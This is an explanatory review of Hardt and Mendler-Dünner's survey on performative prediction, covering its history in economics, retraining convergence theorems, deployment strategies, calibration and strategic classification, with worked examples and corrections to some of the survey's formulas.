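# "Performative Prediction: Past and Future": Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey

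## The article and the old question behind it, 1928 to 1976

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* is a 2023 survey article by Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, two machine learning researchers in Tübingen, Germany. It is about performativity, the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. A weather forecast does not affect tomorrow's rain, but a forecast about people can change the outcome, because they may hear it and respond or because somebody else may act on it.

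The survey introduces the idea with two examples from digital platforms. If a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. This prediction is self-fulfilling because it makes its own outcome more likely. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and traffic increases, so the prediction is self-negating. Drivers read the traffic forecast and decide for themselves, but the visitor to the video site need never see the prediction, because the service acts on it by rearranging the page.

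Hardt and Mendler-Dünner posted the first version of their article online on 25 October 2023 and a revised version on 20 May 2025. *Statistical Science* published the article in August 2025 (volume 40, issue 3). The revision keeps the original argument and adds material, including a discussion of models that learn from their own output and a rough estimate of how much web traffic Google can redirect. In both versions, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the main content comes from several joint works with Meena Jagadeesan, Juan Carlos Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic. Perdomo was the lead author of the 2020 paper that founded the field, so the article is best read as an account of a young research area by some of the people who started it.

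### Morgenstern's objection and the reply of 1954

The history in the survey begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann. Statistics was advancing quickly in the 1920s, and many of Morgenstern's contemporaries wanted to use it to forecast the economy. In his 1928 habilitation thesis (the second dissertation that German-speaking universities expected of future professors), Morgenstern argued that the tools of economic theory and statistics could not produce valid economic forecasts.

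Morgenstern's reasoning, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reconstruct it, starts from a forecast that has authority and a wide audience. People act on the forecast, and their actions change the economy and therefore the outcome being predicted. Suppose a respected institute announces a high price for wheat next year. Farmers plant more wheat and the price falls. The institute might try to allow for this reaction by announcing a lower price, but farmers will react to that forecast too. Morgenstern held that this difficulty affected predictions about social events in general, but not forecasts of natural events.

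The weak point is the last step, from "the forecast influences the outcome" to "the forecast must be wrong". Two papers published in 1954 attacked it. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studied forecasts of prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may move voters towards the candidate who is ahead (a bandwagon effect) or the one who is behind (an underdog effect). Simon said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek.

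Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which stay with the forecaster and cannot change events, from public ones, which can change events because people learn of them or act on them. They asked under what conditions a public prediction could influence behaviour and still turn out to be right.

The answer needs very little mathematics when the forecast is a single number. Let y be the outcome, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let ŷ be the published forecast. A response function R gives the outcome that follows from each possible forecast:

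y = R(ŷ)

A forecast ŷ comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ), which makes it a fixed point of R. Suppose that R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The gap between outcome and forecast, R(ŷ) − ŷ, cannot be negative at a forecast of 0, since no outcome lies below 0, and cannot be positive at a forecast of 1, since no outcome lies above 1. Because the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero at some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

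On a square graph with forecasts on the horizontal axis and outcomes on the vertical axis, the correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch that diagonal. For a forecast of one number, this follows from the intermediate value theorem of introductory calculus. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result from topology.

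### An election with a correct forecast, and one without

Take an election with a mild bandwagon effect, in which a candidate's share of the vote is

R(ŷ) = 0.3 + 0.4ŷ

Each additional percentage point in the published forecast brings the candidate another 0.4 points on election day. Suppose a pollster's private research correctly indicates that the candidate would get 45% if nobody published a forecast. If the pollster publishes 0.45, the result is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.48, so publishing the estimate makes it wrong, as Morgenstern feared. But if the pollster publishes 0.5, the result is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct even though publishing it gained the candidate five points.

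Self-negation does not rule out a correct forecast either. With an underdog effect such as R(ŷ) = 0.7 − 0.4ŷ, a forecast of 0.6 drives the result down to 0.46, yet a forecast of 0.5 again produces exactly 0.5. What defeats the forecaster is a jump. Suppose that the candidate's supporters turn out in force when the forecast shows a defeat and stay at home otherwise:

R(ŷ) = 0.8 if ŷ is below 0.5, and R(ŷ) = 0.2 if ŷ is 0.5 or more.

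Any forecast below 0.5 leads to a result of 0.8, and any forecast of 0.5 or above leads to a result of 0.2. No forecast comes true, because the curve jumps across the diagonal at 0.5 without touching it.

How much this matters depends on who is responding. In a large electorate, voters probably react at different thresholds, so their combined response may be close to a smooth curve. This smoothing does not occur when a single authority intervenes whenever a forecast crosses a fixed threshold. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, has since proved a result that does not require continuity, for forecasts that may be randomized.

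As Perdomo points out, the 1954 result also establishes only that a correct prediction exists and gives no efficient way to find one. In the first election, the pollster had to know the response function R to work out the answer, and in practice pollsters don't know it. Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, studied a model of general exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may fail to exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon therefore refuted the claim that public forecasts must fail, but they did not show that forecasters can generally expect to succeed.

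Economists took up the idea in another form in 1961, when John Muth proposed the hypothesis of rational expectations. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, described it as equating the subjective probability distribution on which people base their decisions with the true one. If people already expect what the best available theory predicts, they learn nothing new from a published forecast. Muth himself concluded that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense would have no substantial effect on the economy unless it rested on inside information.

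Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that some economists hoped this line of theory would eliminate the problem of performativity. It does so largely by assumption, and it does not cover the video example, where the prediction has its effect through the page layout, regardless of what the visitor expected. The economists' work had little influence on statistics and machine learning. Until recently, the standard theory in those fields assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the process that generates the data.

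### Prophecies, theories and categories

Sociologists and philosophers worked on related questions over the same decades. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". He defined it more narrowly than the survey uses it, as a belief that is false at first but provokes behaviour that makes it true. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its depositors come to believe it is failing.

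In the bank example, if depositors believe whatever a forecaster announces, "nobody will withdraw" and "everybody will withdraw" may both be correct public predictions. The fixed-point argument leaves open which one to announce. Depositors prefer the first, but a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose it over the second.

In 1963, the philosopher Roger Buck wrote that a prediction can be "reflexive" only if its truth or falsity depends on whether it has been made public. This is also narrower than performativity. In the bandwagon election, the prediction "the candidate will get more than 40%" is true whether or not the pollster publishes a figure of 45%. Publishing that figure still has a causal influence, because it moves three percentage points of the vote.

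Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite Merton, Buck, and the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose work on utterances that perform an action, such as a promise, is the source of the word "performative". They also name two kinds of performativity that their framework leaves out.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the performativity of economic theory, with the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options as his central case. Traders adopted the formula, and their use of it helped bring market prices closer to what it implied. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner place this outside their framework because the market changes through the practice of applying the theory rather than through a model's predictions as such. Their mathematics describes the data that result from using a particular predictive model, not the effects of a theory on how a whole profession calculates and trades.

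The other omission is what the philosopher Ian Hacking called the looping effect. A classification of people creates or changes a social category, the people in the category change in response, and the classification has to change with them. Psychiatric diagnoses were among Hacking's main examples. A diagnosis may change how patients think and behave, and doctors may then revise their description of the condition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accept that looping occurs in machine learning applications but say that their formalism does not adequately capture it. They do not explain why, but the reason may be in their definitions. Their framework allows changes in the number of people with a given label and in those people's characteristics, but the list of possible labels stays fixed, and there is no obvious place for a label whose meaning changes.

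### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Neither version of the survey names the Lucas critique or Goodhart's law, two well-known ideas from the mid-1970s that come close to performativity. The omission is a little surprising, because the survey discusses microfoundations, the programme of deriving the behaviour of a whole economy from the choices of individuals, and Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) presents that programme as the economists' response to Lucas.

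Lucas was criticising the way economists used statistical models to compare policies. The models had the general form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x contains the policy variables (tax rates, for example), ε is random disturbance, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, economists put different values of x into the equation and left θ alone. Lucas objected that θ reflects the decisions of households and firms, and that these decisions depend on what households and firms expect from policy. A new policy rule therefore changes θ as well, and the old estimate is no guide to what will happen.

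His example is the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the model Lucas used, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm partly mistakes general inflation for a better price for its own goods. Suppose inflation averages 2%, firms expect that rate, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by 1%. An economist who fits a line to data from such years will conclude that permanent inflation of 4% would keep output 1% higher. But firms would come to expect 4%, and without the surprise, output would return to its trend.

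The main difference from performativity, where the prediction itself sets off the change, is that a change of policy would undo the relationship the economist's calculation relied on even if no forecast were published. Lucas thought well of the same models as tools for short-term forecasting, and wrote that his conclusion was only occasionally significant for that purpose. Hardt and Recht add that modelling change over time more elaborately would not solve the problem Lucas identified, since the models he attacked were already dynamic.

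Perdomo nevertheless treats the old forecasting problem as central to the Lucas critique. This seems right about the mechanism, since in both cases people act on expectations that can change. Lucas's remedy also resembles a public prediction that comes true. He argued that people's responses become predictable when they and the outside observer expect the same policy, and concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses must take citizens into their confidence.

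The economist Charles Goodhart proposed his law in 1975: an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote the original wording in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

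Hardt and Recht give a good example of Goodhart's law, though they don't call it that. In 1696 King William III of England wanted to tax people in proportion to their wealth, but an income tax seemed too unpopular. He instead taxed the number of windows in their houses, which was a reasonable indicator of wealth at the time. People bricked up their windows, and a whole row of houses in Edinburgh went without bedroom windows. As a result, the number of windows became a poorer guide to wealth.

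The window tax involves people who react, as performativity usually does, but Goodhart's law does not require a reaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error, and keep only the candidates who score highest on it. Among those candidates, the measure tracks the goal less closely than it did in the full group, and if extreme errors are common enough, the correlation can become negative. This happens without any candidate changing, because selecting for high scores favours large errors. Performativity, in turn, does not require any relationship to break down. In the bandwagon election, the published forecast of 50% changes the vote and is still exactly right.

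## The 2020 framework: what happens when a model changes its own data

The economists of 1954 studied a single published forecast, whereas a machine learning system makes a separate prediction for each person, using a model that engineers fit to past data and refit when the data change. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for the machine learning case in *Performative Prediction* (2020), and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner build the technical part of their survey on that framework.

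### Definitions and a worked example

A model uses a person's features x to predict an outcome y. Its predictions depend on a list of numbers θ, the parameters, and a loss function assigns a penalty to each error. The model's risk is its average loss on given data. Standard theory assumes a fixed data distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The map does not specify how deployment changes the data, but it assumes that deploying the same model always leads to the same distribution, regardless of which models were deployed before.

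Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that result from deploying model φ.

- The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data its own deployment produces: PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).
- A model is performatively optimal if no available model has a lower performative risk.
- A model θₛ is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so that no θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θₛ)). Retraining leaves such a model unchanged.

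The framework also needs a limit on how strongly the data react. The map has sensitivity ε if, for any two models,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

Here ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the parameters, and W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, deployment has no effect on the data.

The following example adapts one from Perdomo and colleagues. A school predicts whether pupils will pass an exam. Half the pupils have good past grades (x = 1) and half have poor ones (x = −1). The model gives each pupil a probability of 1/2 + θx, while the true probability is

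1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25.

If the model gives every pupil a 50% chance of passing (θ = 0), 60% of the pupils with good grades pass and 40% of the others do. A larger θ widens this gap, perhaps because teachers expect more of one group and less of the other, so the predictions are partly self-fulfilling. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

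Suppose the engineers start with θ = 0. The best fit to the resulting data is θ = 0.1. Deploying that model moves the pass rates to 62.5% and 37.5%, so the best fit becomes 0.125, and after another round, 0.131. The sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133, the stable model, whose predictions of 63.3% and 36.7% match the pass rates that result from deploying it.

The performative risk, however, works out as 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.5θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.2.

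| Model | Loss on the stable model's data | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Stable (θ = 0.133) | 0.2322 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.2) | 0.2367 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model predicts a 70% pass rate for pupils with good grades, but only 65% of them pass. Its exaggerated predictions push the pass rates further from 50%, which makes the results easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. If the engineers retrained after deploying it, the parameter would fall to 0.15, then 0.1375, moving back towards the stable model.

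There is no such gap when a prediction can be exactly right. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a traffic example. Suppose rain would add 10 minutes to a trip, but each minute of predicted delay deters enough drivers to cut the actual delay by a quarter of a minute. A predicted delay of 8 minutes is then correct, since 10 − 0.25 × 8 = 8. The loss is zero, so the stable model is also optimal. Exam results, by contrast, are partly random, so every model of them has some error.

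Hardt and Mendler-Dünner draw three differences between their subject and economic forecasting. First, machine learning does not presuppose that perfect prediction is possible, even when the prediction is kept private. Second, it allows predictions to change people's features as well as their outcomes. The exam is a case of outcome performativity, where only the outcomes change. Third, the causal influence comes from the combined effects of many individual predictions, whereas the economists considered one central forecast about the whole economy.

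### Learning and steering

Suppose the school is using model φ and considers replacing it with θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of the new model into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning means lowering the first part by fitting the data as they are. Steering means lowering the part in brackets by moving the data to where the model's loss is smaller. For a switch from the stable model to the optimal one, the equation is 0.2300 = 0.2367 − 0.0067. The first part rises by 0.0044, steering lowers the loss by 0.0067, and the total loss falls by 0.0022.

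Engineers can check whether a model is stable by refitting it on the data they have and seeing whether anything improves. This doesn't work for optimality, because data collected under one model don't show what would happen if they deployed another. In the example, the optimal model looks worse than the stable one on every dataset collected under the stable model.

Lower loss also doesn't guarantee a better result for the people the model makes predictions about. Pupils with poor grades pass 40% of the time when the model gives everyone a 50% chance of passing, 36.7% of the time under the stable model, and 35% under the optimal one. The school's predictions improve partly because more of these pupils fail.

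Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable and an optimal model are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where ε is the sensitivity, L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves in θ. The bound can be loose. In the exam example, with θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.5 and the actual distance is 0.067.

### Why retraining converges, and when it fails

The central theorem of the 2020 paper has three conditions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. It must be β-smooth in the data: moving a data point by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to θ) by at most βd. And the sensitivity ε must be below γ/β. Then exactly one stable model exists, and after k rounds of retraining

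‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^k ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

The proof compares what retraining produces after two different deployments, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the best fit to D(θ).

1. By the definition of sensitivity, D(θ) and D(φ) are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart. Smoothness then implies that the average gradients on the two datasets, measured at the same parameters, differ by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
2. Measure both gradients at G(φ). On D(φ) the gradient there is zero, because G(φ) minimizes the risk on that data. (If the minimum lies on the boundary of the allowed parameters, an inequality takes the place of this step.) On D(θ) its length is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
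3. Strong convexity makes the gradient on D(θ) grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from G(θ). At G(φ) its length is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.

Together these give

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, a round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most that factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one model that retraining leaves unchanged, and applying the inequality k times with φ = θₛ gives the rate of convergence. In the exam example, γ and β are both 2, so the factor is 0.25. The distance from the stable model shrinks by this factor each round, from 0.1333 to 0.0333, 0.0083 and 0.0021.

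Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one condition is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however small the sensitivity. One example is the linear loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, where deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying θ = −1 makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, although θ = 0 is stable. Retraining can also fail to converge when the loss is strongly convex but not smooth, because a small shift in the data may then change the gradient a lot.

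Suppose a model estimates an average that equals 10 + εθ once the estimate θ is public, where ε is the sensitivity. With squared loss, the sensitivity threshold γ/β is 1. For ε = 0.5 the stable estimate is 20, but for ε = 1 each round of retraining adds 10 to the estimate, so no stable estimate exists. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) contains an example with no equilibrium at any sensitivity at or above the threshold.

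The theorem guarantees convergence only below the threshold, but particular systems may converge well above it. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, simulated loan applicants who adjust their data in response to a credit model, at a sensitivity far above the threshold. Exact retraining oscillated wildly, while a variant that penalizes large changes from one model to the next converged to the stable model at several penalty settings.

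### Learning from samples: greedy and lazy deployment

Exact retraining requires complete knowledge of D(θ), but engineers see only samples from it. The original paper's guarantee for samples needed a number of data points that grows exponentially with the number of features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts θ slightly after each data point. Only deployed updates change the data, so engineers must also choose how often to deploy the model. Greedy deployment releases the model after every update, while lazy deployment makes many updates on data from the last released model before the next release.

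Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that greedy deployment converges under the conditions of the retraining theorem and a limit on the randomness of the gradients. The expected squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps, the same rate as without performativity. But performativity reduces the strength of convexity from γ to γ − εβ, or from 2 to 1.5 in the exam example, so convergence slows as ε approaches the threshold.

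Drusvyatskiy and Xiao explain why such methods work. The algorithm needs the gradient on the stable model's data but observes the gradient on the current model's data. The difference is at most εβ times the distance to the stable model, so it vanishes as the algorithm gets closer. Relative to the length of the gradient it needs, the error is at most ρ = εβ/γ. It follows that the angle between the two gradients satisfies

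cos(angle) ≥ √(1 − ρ²)

The survey prints this inequality with ≤ instead of ≥. An upper bound on the cosine would allow the two gradients to point in opposite directions, which the argument has to rule out. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao prove the correct bound in an appendix. It keeps the angle between the gradients below about 14.5 degrees when ρ is 0.25.

The survey's formula for lazy deployment also needs correcting. Suppose the engineers collect a number of data points proportional to k^α after the k-th release, and want an expected squared distance of at most δ. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, they need about (1/δ)^(1/α) releases. The survey has 1/δ^α. For δ = 0.0001 and α = 2, and leaving constants aside, the correct figure is 100 releases, against 10,000 for greedy deployment. The misprinted formula gives 100 million, which would defeat the purpose of waiting. The price of fewer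 releases is more data, roughly a million points in this case against 10,000. (A smaller slip affects the bound for greedy deployment, where the survey has 8β² in the denominator and the original has 8L², with L a constant from the limit on randomness.)

In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment did better when performative effects were weak and lazy deployment did better when they were strong. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao later showed that the number of releases needs to grow only logarithmically with the required accuracy, while still using data efficiently. Needing fewer releases helps when each one is expensive or when people need time to adjust to a new model.

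### Models trained on their own output

A data feedback loop arises when a model's output enters the training data of later models, as happens when generated text spreads online. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat this as a variant of retraining, and a simple case shows the connection. Suppose a model estimates an average whose true value is m, and a share λ of its training data comes from the previous model. The next estimate is then

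θₖ₊₁ = (1 − λ)m + λθₖ

Each round multiplies the distance from m by λ, so retraining converges to m as long as some real data remain. If λ = 1, every estimate is stable, and retraining does not move the model back towards m. With finite samples, the random error of each round carries over into the next.

The survey cites a theorem of this kind by Bertrand and colleagues (2023), who proved that retraining a generative model converges if the proportion of generated data is small enough. It also describes a hypothetical scenario for large language models called model collapse, in which a model trained on generated data no longer captures important parts of the original distribution. Under the framework, convergence alone is weak reassurance, because a collapsed model may be stable.

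Some feedback loops are deliberate. Designers of dynamic benchmarks take examples that current models get wrong and add them to a test set, hoping that later models will learn from them.

### Calibrated forecasts when responses jump

Many institutions act on thresholds. A school may give extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of passing is below a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can cause a large change in the outcome. Such a response has no finite sensitivity, and the election with a jump in section one had no correct forecast.

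Perdomo showed in 2025 that randomized forecasts overcome this obstacle when predictions change only outcomes and the outcomes are bounded. The standard is calibration, which means that about 70% of the cases given a 70% forecast should turn out positive. Multicalibration, a stronger standard, requires the same agreement within many groups of people. Perdomo starts from existing algorithms that forecast sequentially and keep their accumulated errors small even when an adversary picks the outcomes. The final forecaster chooses one of the algorithm's past prediction rules at random for each new case. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n after n observations, no matter how discontinuously outcomes respond to the forecasts.

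For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, Perdomo also proved that a multicalibrated forecaster is performatively stable with respect to the models used in the calibration tests. But a stable forecaster can still perform very poorly. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 after a forecast p of up to 0.5, and p − 0.01 after a higher forecast. No single forecast matches the probability that results from it. A forecaster who chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, but has a squared loss of about 1/4, the worst possible here. Always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 gives a loss of 0.01.

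The calibration in this example is also limited, because the errors cancel only in tests that treat nearly identical forecasts alike. The event follows 51% of the forecasts of exactly 0.5 and about 49% of those just above it. Perdomo's theorem is therefore a stronger answer to Morgenstern on accuracy than the 1954 papers were, but it also shows that accuracy may have little value if the forecaster ignores steering.

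### From a sample to a population

A firm may try a model on some users before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well such a model generalizes when the sample, the population or both react to it. Its bounds on the error grow with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. The more a model changes its sample, the less it can learn from that sample about other people. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite.

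Rodemann and colleagues applied the bounds to German employment records, using logistic regression to predict who would stay unemployed. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature 14 days later. With 95% probability, the model's loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by at most about 0.3. Ordinary sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this and performativity for the other 0.29. This is a weak guarantee, even though only 3% of the sample reacted, since a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. They present the exercise as an illustration because records of the predictions actually made are usually unavailable.

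Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also report a result by Li and colleagues (2025) on statistical inference. After any fixed number of retraining rounds, the difference between a model trained on samples of size n and one trained on the whole population is approximately normal, with a spread proportional to 1/√n. Analysts can estimate that spread and use it to attach error margins to a retrained model. The approximation holds for large samples and assumes that the population's response depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones.

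### Equilibrium as a goal

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, object that researchers treat performativity as a technical problem to solve by finding an equilibrium. They argue that it is the normal condition of applied machine learning and that institutions need to engage with it continuously. When a prosecutor's office ranks cases with a model, for example, the scores influence which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse. De Unánue and Sobrino would judge the model by comparing its effects with those of the office's earlier practice.

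Hardt and Mendler-Dünner favor equilibrium less than this objection suggests. They compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs, and note that a model with lower loss may exist. The objection is stronger against the assumption that the distribution map is fixed, since institutions and the people they deal with change over time. Researchers have begun to relax that assumption. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a later survey, describes an algorithm for maps that vary over time.

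Monitoring and retraining a model are not enough by themselves, however. A school that checked its exam model every year and retrained it whenever the fit worsened would end up with the stable model, under which fewer pupils with poor grades pass. The school would notice this problem only if it checked the pass rates as well as the fit.

### Weaker forms of convexity

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner leave open whether retraining converges under weaker versions of strong convexity. One candidate, from Boris Polyak's 1963 work, requires only that the gradient be large wherever the risk is far above its minimum. Some non-convex functions meet this condition, which matters in practice because a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters.

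The linear example above shows that ordinary convexity is not sufficient. Perdomo and colleagues suggested adding a quadratic penalty to a convex loss, which makes it strongly convex but slightly changes the problem. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao's gradient argument requires only the average loss on the stable model's data to be strongly convex, not the loss on each data point.

Perdomo's 2025 theorem avoids the question of convexity in one important case. It does not require convexity in the parameters of its comparison models, which may include neural networks. However, it covers only changes in outcomes and replaces retraining with a calibration algorithm. Strong convexity remains a common assumption for retraining itself, and Rodemann and colleagues relied on it for all their bounds in 2026.

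## Since 2021: finding the best model and predicting how people will respond

The stable model that retraining leads to can be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic proved this with a small example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021). Deploying θ produces the outcome z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −1 and 1, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to θ = 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

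### Why the optimum is hard to find

Engineers usually improve a model by following the gradient of its risk. The gradient of the performative risk has two parts. One describes how the loss changes on the current data, which engineers can compute. The other describes how the data would change, which they can see only after deploying a different model. They can estimate the gradient by deploying slightly altered models and comparing the losses, but for a model with d parameters, this takes roughly d²/Δ² samples to come within Δ of the lowest risk.

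Even that guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex, so that a series of small improvements cannot end at a poor local minimum. A convex loss doesn't ensure this, as the example shows. Miller and colleagues added a condition called mixture dominance. Take any two models and a third model partway between them. The data that the third model produces must give an average loss no higher than the corresponding mixture of the other two models' data. Under this condition, and with the γ, β and ε of the retraining theorem, the performative risk is strongly convex with constant

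γ − 2εβ

whenever this number is positive. The sensitivity must therefore be below γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining.

The survey prints the constant as β − 2εγ, which cannot be right. If ε is 0, the performative risk is ordinary risk, and the constant must be γ. (In the exam example γ and β are both 2, so either formula gives 1, the correct value.)

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the data are normally distributed around εθ and the loss is half the squared error, the performative risk is ½(ε − 1)²θ² plus a constant, which is convex for every ε. When ε is above 1, θ = 0 is both the optimum and the only stable model. Retraining multiplies θ by ε each round, so it moves away from 0, but a method that lowers the performative risk directly can still reach it.

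### Searching by deployment

Without convexity, engineers have to explore the whole range of models. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, pointed out that engineers learn more from each trial than the gambler does. After deploying θ they have a dataset, and they can calculate how any other model θ′ would have performed on it. What remains uncertain is how far the data would move if they deployed θ′:

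|PR(θ′) − Risk(θ′, D(θ))| ≤ Lε‖θ′ − θ‖

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

In the exam example, with θ between 0 and 0.5, L is 1 and ε is 0.25. Suppose the school has deployed only θ = 0, with a loss of 0.25. On the data it collected, the model θ = 0.5 has a loss of 0.40. Deploying that model could change this loss by at most 0.125, so its performative risk is at least 0.275, and the school can discard it without deploying it. The same calculation rules out every model with θ above 0.45. If the school had recorded only the loss of 0.25, it could not have ruled out any models.

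The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues repeats this step on an ever finer grid of the remaining models. It needs no convexity, but it is slow. After T deployments, the excess risk of the final model shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters and can be smaller if few models are close to optimal. For d = 10, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. (The survey gives the rate as n^(1/(1+d)), which would mean that the error grows with more data. The exponent needs a minus sign.)

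Each deployment also affects people. A bank that tests a bad credit model turns down real applicants, and the algorithm sometimes deploys a model that already looks poor, because the resulting data help to evaluate similar models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest borrowing methods from safe reinforcement learning, which restrict exploration to choices with acceptable consequences. The bound above is a start, since the school can use it to work out, before deploying θ = 0.1, that the loss will be at most 0.265. But low prediction error doesn't rule out harm, as happens to the pupils with poor grades in the exam example.

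### Strategic classification

Assumptions about how people respond can replace some of this exploration. The best-known set comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which describes a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury announces a classifier. The Contestant, who knows it exactly, changes his features if the benefit of a better decision outweighs the burden of changing them. Only his features change, and the Jury still wants to classify him as he was before.

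Suppose that approval for a loan is worth 1 to an applicant, raising a score costs 2 per point, and applicants with true scores of 0.6 or more are qualified. True scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but applicants can raise their reported scores above 1. If the firm sets the cutoff at 0.6, applicants with true scores as low as 0.1 will raise their scores enough to be approved. The firm can restore perfect accuracy by moving the cutoff to 1.1, because reaching it would cost anyone below 0.6 more than approval is worth. But a qualified applicant with a true score of 0.8 must then pay 0.6 to be approved, when they would have paid nothing if nobody gamed the system.

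*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) introduced a measure of this harm called social burden, the average cost that qualified people must pay to be classified as qualified. The firm can reduce it only by accepting more errors:

| Cutoff | Unqualified people approved (share of all applicants) | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 25% | 0.16 |
| 1.1 | 0% | 0.60 |

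The burden can also fall unevenly. At a cutoff of 1.1, every qualified applicant gets a loan in the end, but an applicant with a true score of 0.65 bears a burden of 0.9, while one with 0.95 bears 0.3. If one group's qualified members mostly have scores near 0.65, that group bears a far larger burden for the same approval rate. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that equal true positive rates, a common fairness standard, do not guarantee a small gap in burden between groups.

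Finding the best classifier is easy in this example because there is one score and a simple cost. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues gave efficient, nearly optimal algorithms for a class of costs they call separable, but the problem is intractable in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no algorithm can find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change improves, in polynomial time in every case unless P = PLS. That would mean that a large family of apparently hard local search problems is easy.

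### Three problems with perfectly rational applicants

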